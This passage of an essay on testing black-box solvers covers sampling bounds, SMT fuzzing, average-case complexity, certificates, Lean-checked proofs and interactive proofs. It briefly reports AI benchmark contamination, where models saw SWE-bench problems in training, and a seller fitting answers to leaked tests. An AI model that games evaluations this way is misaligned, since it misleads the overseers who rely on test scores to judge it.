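| One test per class, failures fill half of two classes | 75% |
| One test per class, failures fill one whole class | 100% |

Partitioning helps only if the failures are concentrated in a few classes, and the tester needs a good idea of where the failures are to arrange that. If the classes differ in size, partitioning can do much worse than random choice. For example, when one class holds 90% of the inputs and all the failures, a single test from that class has only about a 1% chance of finding a failure. *STADS* (2018) reviews later work and reports that experiments have supported Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion.

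Boundary testing concentrates on inputs at the edges of classes, where programmers often make mistakes. If an adding program fails only when one of its inputs is 2³² − 1, the largest number that fits in 32 bits, a tester who starts with the largest allowed values finds the fault immediately, whereas random pairs of 32-bit numbers expose it about once in two billion tries.

The best evidence for boundary testing that I would point to is an experiment on real aircraft software.

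Reid (1997), in *An Empirical Analysis of Equivalence Partitioning, Boundary Value Analysis and Random Testing*, compared the three techniques on a system of about 20,000 lines of code. Reid considered every input that each technique allowed, rather than one set of tests per technique, and calculated the chance of detecting each fault. Boundary testing was more than twice as effective as either of the others. Random testing needed eight tests per module to match partition testing and about 50,000 to match boundary testing.

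These results concern honest mistakes. The combination lock described earlier has no edge to try, because its designer could choose any six digits.

Adversarial testers look for inputs that make the box fail, often by altering inputs that have caused trouble before. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) tested Z3 and CVC4, two mature and widely used SMT solvers, this way in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*. Their tool, OpFuzz, swaps one operator in an existing formula for another that fits in the same place, such as "=" for ">". It then runs both solvers on the new formula and checks whether their answers disagree.

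A small change to a test input can determine whether an error appears. For the constraint a × b = 1, CVC4 returned a = −3/2 and b = −1/2, whose product is 3/4. The error disappeared when Winterer and colleagues changed the "=" to ">".

In a year of testing, OpFuzz found 819 bugs that developers confirmed. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, the most serious kind, in which a solver gives the wrong verdict. Before such campaigns began, users had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 in over three years and fewer than 50 in CVC4 in over eight.

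OpFuzz also found 157 soundness bugs in Z3 alone, compared with 25 for YinYang, an earlier tool that combines formulas so that the right answer is known in advance. The campaigns took place at different times and with different amounts of effort, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that requiring known answers can rule out many useful inputs.

Later tools have kept finding bugs. *Once4All* (2025), which uses a language model to write programs that generate formulas, found 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4's successor, cvc5. Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years. In a six-month campaign, *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) found another wrong verdict from Z3, on a formula that mixes whole-number arithmetic with a cosine.

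None of these bug counts gives a failure rate. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish testing to find failures, which needs peculiar inputs, from testing to gain confidence, which needs typical ones. Passing a thousand deliberately difficult formulas doesn't support the 3/m bound for everyday formulas, but a thousand everyday formulas would include very few difficult ones. A tester with a limited budget has to divide it between the two kinds of input.

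### Keeping the tests unseen

All these methods fail if the box already has the answers. Suppose it can solve 40% of new problems, but half the test problems were in the material the seller used to build it. If it gets all of those right, it scores 70%, and the tester can't tell why from the score alone.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies used to compare the programming ability of their models. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the test had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores, and many of the answer checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them.

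The safest course is to generate the tests after the seller has handed over the box, and to use each only once. A seller who learns which tests failed can add those answers to the next version. Even a fresh planted instance can reveal its solution if the tester's random numbers are predictable. If they all follow from a 32-bit starting value, a seller who knows the generator can find the planted solution by trying at most about four billion values.

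The RSA numbers remained useful as test inputs for decades after they were published because nobody knew their factors. The factors of the 896-bit number are now known, so a box that produces them may have looked them up.

### The dispute over puzzle tests

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They chose four puzzles, partly to avoid leaked answers. They could make each puzzle harder step by step, and a simulator checked every move. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, which the researchers took as a sign of fundamental limits in how the models reason.

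Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with the help of the AI model Claude Opus. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen objected that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the simulator had counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits. The models did well when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves.

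The first objection is right that some of the puzzles were impossible. An easy check would have caught this, because six pairs and a boat can be in at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, which a computer can search almost instantly. But impossible puzzles don't account for all the failures, since one model failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Output limits also don't explain the trouble with eight disks, which take only 255 moves.

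Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time.

Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They told a language model the strategy to follow, asked it for one move at a time, and used votes among repeated answers to filter out mistakes. The box in their experiment was the model plus the program that divided the work and counted the votes, so its success doesn't contradict the failures of a model working alone.

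## Why success on average is weak evidence about the worst case

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, such as the countries on a map and the borders between them. Three-colouring a graph is NP-complete, but Goldenberg and Karthik C.S. (2019) point out in *Hardness Amplification of Optimization Problems* that it is easy on almost all random graphs.

Suppose a tester makes a graph with 4,000 points by tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to draw a line between them. A program splits the points into 1,000 groups of four and looks for a group in which all six pairs have lines. Such a group needs four colours, so if the program finds one, it answers "no, three colours are not enough", and otherwise it gives up. Each group has all six lines with probability 1/64, so the chance that the program gives up is (63/64)^1000, or about one in seven million.

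The program would almost certainly pass thousands of random tests. But it gives up on a map as simple as one country surrounded by a ring of five others. That map needs four colours, although no four of its countries all border one another.

### What "correct on average" means

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in 1986, and Russell Impagliazzo revised its definitions in 1995. In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy...* (2007), Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma define a distributional problem as a pair (L, D), where L is a decision problem and D gives a probability distribution Dₙ over the inputs of each size n. D is samplable if an efficient randomized program can generate inputs according to Dₙ. Samplable distributions are meant to model real-life inputs.

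An algorithm A is correct with probability p(n) if, for every large enough n,

Pr[A(x) = L(x)] ≥ p(n), where x is drawn from Dₙ.

If p(n) = 1 − 1/n, for example, the algorithm may be wrong on 1% of inputs of size 100 and on 0.1% of inputs of size 1,000. The rule of three can bound the error rate at the sizes the tester tried, but not at larger sizes, so even the average-case claim goes beyond what the tests show.

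This definition, which is Impagliazzo's, allows a fast algorithm to give an occasional wrong answer, but Levin's does not. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* that Levin's definition essentially requires either the right answer or the output FAIL on every input, and limits how often FAIL may occur. The three-colouring program meets this requirement if it prints FAIL when it gives up. A box that is always right but occasionally very slow also meets it if the tester sets a time limit and counts every overrun as FAIL.

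A tester can see when a box runs out of time, but a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" looks just like a right one. Making the box guess when time runs out turns rare slowness into rare errors. There is no general way to turn rare errors into rare slowness, because nothing marks the wrong answers.

Average running time is a poor measure of how slow a box is on rare inputs. Suppose a box takes n² steps on most inputs but 2ⁿ steps on one input in every 2ⁿ. At n = 50, it averages about 2,501 steps. Suppose the same program then runs on a machine that takes t² steps to do what the first box did in t. The slow input now takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which raises the average to more than 10¹⁵.

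A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a one in a billion chance of trying the slow one. If the tester misses it, the measured average on the second machine will be 6.25 million steps, too low by a factor of more than 100 million. Levin's definition avoids this problem because it depends on how quickly the share of unfinished inputs falls as the time limit rises.

### Random 3-SAT

Leitsch and colleagues give no example to support their dismissal of random tests, but random 3-SAT shows what they could have had in mind.

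To make a random 3-SAT formula, the tester fixes the number of variables n and the number of clauses m, then picks each clause at random. A given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ·(7/8)^m. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, this is about 0.00002. At most about one in 49,000 such formulas has a solution, so a box that always answers "unsatisfiable" would also be right almost every time here.

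Random formulas with few clauses per variable are usually easy to solve. If a variable never appears with "not" in front of it, a solver can safely set it to true and delete every clause that contains it. If it appears only with "not", the solver can set it to false and delete those clauses too. In 1993 Andrei Broder, Alan Frieze and Eli Upfal proved that repeating this step solves almost all large random formulas with fewer than about 1.63 clauses per variable.

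Physicists calculated in 2002 that large random formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque had found in 1992 that the hardest random formulas are near this ratio. They used a solver that guesses values one at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. With few clauses, the solver soon finds one of many solutions, and with many clauses, it reaches contradictions after a few guesses. Near 4.27, there are few solutions or none, and a wrong guess may lead to a contradiction only much later.

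A tester who reports results on "random formulas" therefore has to state the ratio of clauses to variables. The coin-tossed formulas described earlier had about 480 clauses for ten variables, a ratio of 48, which is one reason they were a poor test.

The formulas with more clauses are easier, but still hard for most SAT solvers, which rely on resolution, a form of reasoning that combines two clauses to derive a third. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above the threshold, almost every random formula needs a resolution proof of exponential length. The proofs get shorter as the ratio rises.

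Choosing the hardest ratio still doesn't test the worst case. A formula can encode the claim that eleven pigeons fit into ten holes with no two sharing a hole. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the impossibility grow exponentially with the number of holes. A solver could do well on random formulas at a ratio of 4.27 and still get stuck on this one, which a random generator would almost never produce.

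### The simplex method

George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, solves linear programs, which are problems of maximising a weighted sum within certain limits. An example is maximising a factory's profit with a fixed supply of materials. The limits enclose a region with flat sides, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the sum each time. In practice, the number of moves is usually a small multiple of the number of limits.

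In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found linear programs on which the method is extremely slow. In one version with three variables, the task is to maximise 100x + 10y + z, where no variable is negative and

- x ≤ 1
- 20x + y ≤ 100
- 200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000.

The region is a distorted cube with eight corners. Dantzig's rule always increases whichever variable would currently raise the total most per unit. The total starts at zero and rises to 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100, 9,900 and 10,000, so the method visits every corner. The best corner has x = y = 0 and z = 10,000, and the method could have reached it in one move by increasing z first.

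With n variables, the same construction takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 50 variables would take about 36 years at a million moves a second. Decades of everyday use had given little sign of this. Klee and Minty found it because they knew the rule and could design a problem that made it slow, but someone testing a black box doesn't know what rule it follows.

The cubes are evidence about this method and not about linear programming itself, for which Leonid Khachiyan published a polynomial-time method in 1979.

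### Adding noise to the worst case

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation for why the simplex method works so well despite these cubes. Aaronson's *The converse of smoothed analysis* describes their smoothed analysis as starting with a worst-case instance and then adding some random noise. The smoothed running time is the running time averaged over the noise, for the starting instance that makes this average largest.

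Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ measures the amount of noise. Small random changes to the numbers in an instance that is hard for this version therefore usually make it easy, though the guarantee weakens as the noise shrinks.

This is a good answer for a factory whose costs and delivery times are estimates anyway, but it doesn't justify a seller's promise to solve every input quickly. It also has no obvious counterpart for some problems with exact inputs. For example, adding 2 to a number that someone wants to factor gives a different number, whose factors don't help factor the original.

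Aaronson's post is about the reverse situation, in which somebody takes a random 3-SAT formula with enough clauses to be almost certainly unsatisfiable and chooses which clauses to keep. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had asked whether it is hard to tell if the remaining formula has a solution.

Allan Sly sketched a proof that the problem is as hard as SAT in general if there are slightly more than n random clauses, such as n^1.1. The proof divides the variables into groups. Within each group, it keeps the clauses that are satisfied both when all the group's variables are true and when all are false. With high probability, no other assignment satisfies all these clauses, so each group behaves like a single variable. The random clauses that connect different groups are varied enough to build any 3-SAT formula out of these new variables.

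A large formula from this source is almost always unsatisfiable, so it is easy to judge as a whole. But a customer can create very hard instances by selecting clauses from it, and a tester who samples only whole formulas would not see them.

### Five possible worlds

Nobody knows whether NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case yet easy on every distribution that a tester can generate. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds consistent with what complexity theorists can prove, and he called this one Heuristica. He introduced the worlds with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to set problems that the teacher can solve but the young Gauss can't. Someone testing a black box is in much the same position as the teacher.

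| World | What is true there | Tests that an efficient generator can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy on every input | Only easy ones |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard on some inputs, but easy on average for every samplable distribution | Almost all easy |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Hard ones, but without known solutions |
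| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Hard ones with known solutions |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Hard ones with known solutions |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes may be an example. If it is, the RSA numbers are hard test cases whose factors their creator knew.

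In Heuristica, a tester with a perfect SAT box would struggle to show that the box was special. Whatever efficient generator the tester used, some ordinary fast program would also do well on the problems it produced. This strengthens Finney's worry about the alien box, because even a box that can't solve every NP problem could pass the scientists' tests.

Modern cryptography depends on our world being Minicrypt or Cryptomania. But nobody has ruled out Algorithmica. Doing so would require a proof that P ≠ NP, and even that proof would leave Heuristica possible.

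### When the inputs change

In Heuristica, each good program is tied to a distribution of inputs. Gutfreund and colleagues object that people often don't know the distribution of their inputs precisely, and that it may change. A solver might have an excellent record on random formulas with three clauses per variable. If its owner's formulas gradually change to have 4.2 clauses per variable, the old record is weak evidence of how the solver will perform.

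The inputs also change when someone uses the box for a new purpose. For example, a box that solves SAT on *every* input can also colour maps, because a reduction translates each map into a formula. This isn't guaranteed if the box solves only most random formulas, since the formulas that come from maps share a special structure that random generators almost never produce. The box could fail on all of them with no noticeable effect on its test score.

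Gutfreund and colleagues therefore consider a stronger claim, that a single program does well on every samplable distribution. They use the name Super-Heuristica for a world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but have such programs, and they prove that this world doesn't exist. Unless P = NP, every fast deterministic program for SAT is often wrong on some samplable distribution tailored to it.

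### Turning average success into worst-case success

For some problems, a box that is right on average is enough to solve every instance. Miklós Ajtai found an example in 1996 using lattices. A lattice consists of all the points that can be reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. If the vectors are (7, 3) and (9, 4), then four times the first minus three times the second is (1, 0), which is much shorter than either. Finding the shortest vector is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for hundreds of dimensions.

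Ajtai showed that an algorithm that usually succeeds on lattices drawn from one samplable distribution can be used to solve an approximate version of the problem on *every* lattice. His method starts with fairly short vectors in the given lattice and uses them to generate random points, spread so evenly that the resulting questions look like draws from that distribution, whatever the given lattice is. It then combines the algorithm's answers into shorter vectors in the given lattice and repeats the process with those.

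The worst-case guarantee applies to the box and Ajtai's method together. The box on its own may still fail on a special lattice that someone gives it directly. The tester also has to establish that the box is right on average, and the same sampling limits apply here as to any other claim.

Ajtai's result doesn't extend to SAT. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that the approximate lattice problem is in both NP and coNP, so it is unlikely to be NP-hard. Such results are still possible for problems at least as hard as SAT, such as computing the permanent, a function of matrices. Goldenberg and Karthik C.S. cite Richard Lipton's result that if a program computes the permanent correctly on most inputs, its answers can be used to correct the rest.

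For NP-complete problems, nobody has found a similar method, and there is evidence against the simplest kind. A black-box reduction has to work with any box that is right often enough, however it works inside. The reduction is non-adaptive if all its questions are fixed before any are answered. In 1993 Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow considered non-adaptive reductions in which each question, taken separately, follows the test distribution. They proved that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if an NP-complete problem had such a reduction to an NP problem.

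The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems into levels by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate in them, as in the chess problems described earlier. A collapse to the third level would mean that every problem in the hierarchy could be restated with at most three of these quantifiers. Most complexity theorists think no such collapse happens, but nobody has proved it.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow's argument uses the reduction to check that a formula is unsatisfiable. The checker sends the reduction's questions to a powerful prover that may lie, rather than to a reliable box. The prover has to give a certificate with every "yes", so it can lie only by answering "no".

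Suppose the reduction asks ten questions, the checker runs it a million times, and 30% of questions from the test distribution have the answer "yes". About three million answers should then be "yes", and the true count will rarely differ from this by more than 20,000. If the checker rejects whenever the prover's count falls short by more than 20,000, the prover can hide at most about 40,000 true "yes" answers. At least 960,000 of the runs then have only correct answers, so a majority vote gives the right result.

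Unsatisfiable formulas would thus have proofs that a fast checker could verify if it were given the 30% figure for each size of question. This is slightly weaker than NP = coNP, but it would still collapse the hierarchy.

In 2003 Bogdanov and Trevisan dropped the condition on how the questions are distributed. A reduction might then ask some questions far more often than they occur in the test distribution. There can be only a few such questions, so a box that answered "no" to all of them would still be right on average, and the reduction must work with that box too. The checker can therefore treat them all as answered "no", and much of the proof deals with recognising them. They again conclude that the hierarchy would collapse, this time if there were any non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to a distributional problem in NP.

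This leaves two ways around the result. An adaptive reduction can choose later questions based on earlier answers, as Ajtai's does. A reduction can also use the program's code, but not when the box is closed. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) still describes black-box reductions of this kind as unlikely to exist for NP-complete problems. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) selects results from OpenAI's October release. The selection includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but no result that derives worst-case algorithms for NP from average-case ones.

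Even an easier version of the question remains open, according to Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*. If every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, not just in NP, is easy on average for every samplable distribution, it is still not known whether they are all easy in the worst case.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if all NP problems were easy enough on average, they would all have worst-case algorithms taking time 2^(O(n/log n)), where n is the length of the input. For 3-SAT this guarantees nothing useful. Writing down a formula with v different variables takes at least about v·log v symbols, so the bound is no better than trying all 2^v assignments, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Ordinary algorithms already beat that. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) would be a much larger improvement if the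 n in its title counts variables, but that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Hirahara's bound is more useful for NP problems with much longer certificates.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that a full answer is equivalent to progress on the problem of distinguishing strings that some short program can print within time t from strings that no short program can print even with more time. The open question is whether a fast method that works when "more time" means a power of t implies one that works when it means only t plus a polynomial in the length of the string. They also show that no proof can establish this implication if the proof would still hold when every program has access to the same arbitrary oracle. With some such oracles, every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, but some are still hard in the worst case.

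## Answers that can be checked without solving the problem

Sampling gives a tester an error rate, but a customer usually wants to know whether a particular answer is right. For some problems, the box can supply extra output that proves an answer is right, no matter how often the box is wrong on other inputs. Computer scientists call this output a certificate or a witness.

A satisfying assignment is a certificate for "satisfiable", and a pair of factors is a certificate for "not prime". Mehlhorn describes the general form in *Certifying Algorithms*. A certifying program takes an input x and returns an answer y with a witness w. A separate, much simpler program, the checker, reads x, y and w, and must reject every w if y is wrong.

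Some yes-or-no problems have short certificates for both answers. One is whether the points of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that no two joined points share a colour. If they can, a colouring proves it. If they can't, the graph contains a ring with an odd number of points, and showing that ring proves it, because the colours would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of points.

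Linear equations are another case. Mehlhorn reports that version 4.2 of the mathematics program Mathematica returned 2 when asked for the smallest x with x = 1 and x = 2, and infinity when asked for the largest. A certifying program would have had to answer "no solution" and supply a multiplier for each equation, here −1 and 1. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives the contradiction 0 = 1. Every unsolvable system of linear equations has such multipliers, and the usual method for solving equations can find them.

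Certificates let the tester try inputs whose answers nobody knows, which removes the difficulty that Weyuker described. The seller can keep the program secret, since the tester has to understand only the checker. Certificates also expose wrong answers, so the tester can rerun a randomized box until it returns a valid certificate, trading occasional errors for occasional extra running time. If the box returns a valid certificate three times in four, this takes 4/3 runs on average.

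Mehlhorn argues that every deterministic program could in principle have a certifying counterpart. The witness would consist of the program's text, a proof that the program is correct, and a full record of the run. This would be logically valid, but a seller who wants to keep the program secret could not use it, because the witness includes the program's text.

### Getting an assignment from a box that says only yes or no

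A tester can often extract a certificate from a box that doesn't offer one. Suppose a SAT box prints only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and the formula is

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not x or not z) and (not y or not z).

The tester fixes the variables one at a time, simplifies the formula and asks again.

| Values fixed so far | What is left to satisfy | Box's answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
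| none | all four clauses | satisfiable | there is an assignment to find |
| x true | z, and not z, and (not y or not z) | unsatisfiable | x is false |
| x false, y true | not z | satisfiable | y is true |
| x false, y true, z true | a clause that is already false | unsatisfiable | z is false |

The tester then sets x to false, y to true and z to false in the original formula and finds that all four clauses are true. This procedure is called self-reduction, because it reduces finding an assignment to smaller yes-or-no questions of the same kind. A formula with n variables needs n + 1 questions.

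This test doesn't require trusting the box, because if the formula has no solution, no sequence of answers can produce an assignment that passes the final check. The same idea works for a box that indicates only whether a number has a factor between 2 and k. The smaller factor of an 896-bit number is below 2^448, so repeatedly halving the range finds it in at most 448 questions.

If the assignment fails the check, at least one of the box's answers was wrong, but not necessarily the first. The simplified formulas may look quite unlike the original, so a box that does well only on a particular distribution could answer correctly for the original but not for them.

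Self-reduction cannot catch a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable", because that answer gives the tester no assignment to look for. Program checkers, which compare an answer with the box's answers to other inputs, can catch some of these errors.

### Proving that no assignment works

The direct way to certify "unsatisfiable" is to give a proof. Many SAT solvers can write a proof log, which lists the clauses the solver derived on its way to a contradiction. Take the four clauses

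(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y).

A log for these clauses needs only two lines. The first is "x". To verify it, the checker supposes that x is false. The first clause then requires y to be true and the second requires it to be false, so x must be true. The second line is "contradiction". With x true, the third clause requires y to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. Each line is quick to check because the checker only follows consequences and never has to guess a value.

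The usual format for these logs is DRAT, according to *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. DRAT also allows a line that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A solver can use such lines to introduce new variables as abbreviations. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that the pigeonhole formulas, which need exponentially long proofs in plain resolution, have short proofs when these abbreviations are allowed.

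Logs can still be very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for n = 7,824, and its certificate is a list of colours that fits in a kilobyte. The proof log showing that none exists for n = 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

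No better format can always keep the logs short unless NP = coNP. A box that really does solve SAT in polynomial time would have no time to print an exponentially long log, so a tester who insists on DRAT logs might reject a box that is always right.

### Mathematics checked by computer

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, and a program can check it if someone writes out every step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules.

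On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI had warned in the release notes, which Fortnow quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

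A reader of a proof checked in Lean needs to know exactly which statement Lean checked, but doesn't need to follow the argument. The Unique Games Conjecture had a Lean proof on the day of the release, although as far as Aaronson could tell (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026), almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs by then.

Xena illustrates this with a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is meant to say that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the two-line version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

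*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of OpenAI's results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Even a complete proof may establish less than the paper's headline result. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it covered more.

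Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Lean's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to look at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code exhausted the memory of the writer's computer, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

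The checker may also be faulty. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Lean's creator traces the error to a missing check in the kernel (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A separately written checker called nanoda also accepted the proof, because it also exploited an unrelated bug in the version of nanoda Kumar used.

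The developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. By October they were shipping Lean with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them has a proof of consistency, which the official kernel checked. A dishonest seller would now have to find a proof that fools several programs at once. That is much harder than fooling one, but the Collatz episode shows that two programs may not be enough.

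Checking the proofs reveals little about the system that produced them. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release are about 9% of them. A Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would be just as good if the model had failed at everything else. The model may have given up on the other 91% of the problems instead of producing wrong proofs, so that figure is not an error rate. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes the method as validating only the program runs that occur.

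### Two graphs and a secret coin

A certificate is a fixed text that anyone can check later. In an interactive proof, the tester asks random questions, and the box's answers are convincing because it cannot predict the questions.

Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. If a box's output is that two graphs are isomorphic, it can prove this by giving the renumbering. If its output is that they aren't, a proof has to rule out all n! possible renumberings for graphs with n points. Leitsch and colleagues describe an interactive proof for this case.

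Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and the other is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two lines. In each round, the tester

1. tosses a coin in secret to choose the ring or the triangles;
2. renumbers the six points of the chosen graph at random;
3. sends the result to the box and asks which graph it came from;
4. rejects the claim if the answer doesn't match the coin.

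Suppose the coin selects the ring in the first round, and the renumbered graph has the lines 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5 and 5–1. Following the lines from point 1 leads through all six points, so the box answers "ring". In the second round the coin selects the triangles, and the lines are 1–5, 5–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–2. The path from point 1 returns there after three steps, so the box answers "triangles". A box that can tell the graphs apart will be right in every round.

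Now suppose the claim is false because both graphs are rings, one joining the points in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the other in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6. There are 60 ways to join six numbered points in a ring, and random renumbering makes all 60 equally likely, whichever graph the tester started from. The box therefore receives no information about the coin and has to guess, even if it has unlimited computing power. It passes one round with probability 1/2, two rounds with probability 1/4, and N rounds with probability 2^−N. After twenty rounds, this probability is below one in a million.

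Leitsch and colleagues put the tester's confidence at 1 − 2^−N once the box has passed N rounds. As with the rule of three, this is the chance that the test would catch a false claim, not the chance that the claim is true. Here the difference soon becomes unimportant as rounds are added. After a hundred rounds, a false claim has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of passing, which is low enough to outweigh almost any initial suspicion of the seller.

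The tester never needs a method for comparing graphs. The box does, but it needs nothing more, since it can compare the graph it receives with each of the originals. Leitsch and colleagues allow an "arbitrary" renumbering, but it should be random, because if the tester always used the same one, the box could learn to recognise the two results.

A tester who breaks the rules can also learn something extra by sending a third graph of unknown origin and seeing from the reply which of the two original graphs it matches. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this kind of leak, since it convinces the tester that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Leitsch and colleagues note that the graph protocol can be made zero-knowledge. Such a proof lets a seller show that the box has found a satisfying assignment without handing it over before the customer pays.

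### Checking a count of solutions

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found what is now called the sum-check protocol, a way to check claims that seem to require adding up exponentially many numbers. A tester can use it to verify how many satisfying assignments a formula has, including the claim that it has none and is therefore unsatisfiable.

The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) has four solutions. If x₁ is false, x₂ must be true and x₃ can be true or false. If x₁ is true, x₃ must be true and x₂ can be true or false. The tester wants to confirm the number of solutions without going through the assignments.

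The first step is to turn the formula into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and "and" becomes multiplication. The result is

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

The function g equals 1 for every satisfying assignment and 0 for every other assignment, so its eight values add up to the number of solutions. But g is also defined when the variables are numbers like 3 or 5, and the protocol depends on those values even though they have no logical meaning.

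The box starts by stating the total, 4. It then replaces x₁ with a variable X, adds up g over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, and sends the tester the result, (1 + X)(2 − X) = 2 + X − X². At X = 0 the value is 2, the number of solutions with x₁ false, and at X = 1 it is also 2. These add up to the stated total of 4.

The tester still doesn't know whether the polynomial is the right one, so it picks a random whole number from 0 to 999, say 3, and puts it in for X, which gives −4. The box now has to show that g(3, x₂, x₃), added up over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, comes to −4. This is the same kind of problem with one variable fewer. In the second round the box sends a polynomial in x₂, and in the third a polynomial in x₃. Each time, the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 must add up to the number carried over from the round before.

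The table shows this exchange next to one in which the box gives a false total of 5. The tester happens to pick 3, 5 and 2 both times.

| Round | Tester picks | Message for the true total, 4 | Value carried over | Message for the false total, 5 | Value carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 + X − X² | −4 | 2 + 2X − X² | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2X − 3 | 7 | 5X − 3 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 − 21X | −28 | 14 − 6X | 2 |

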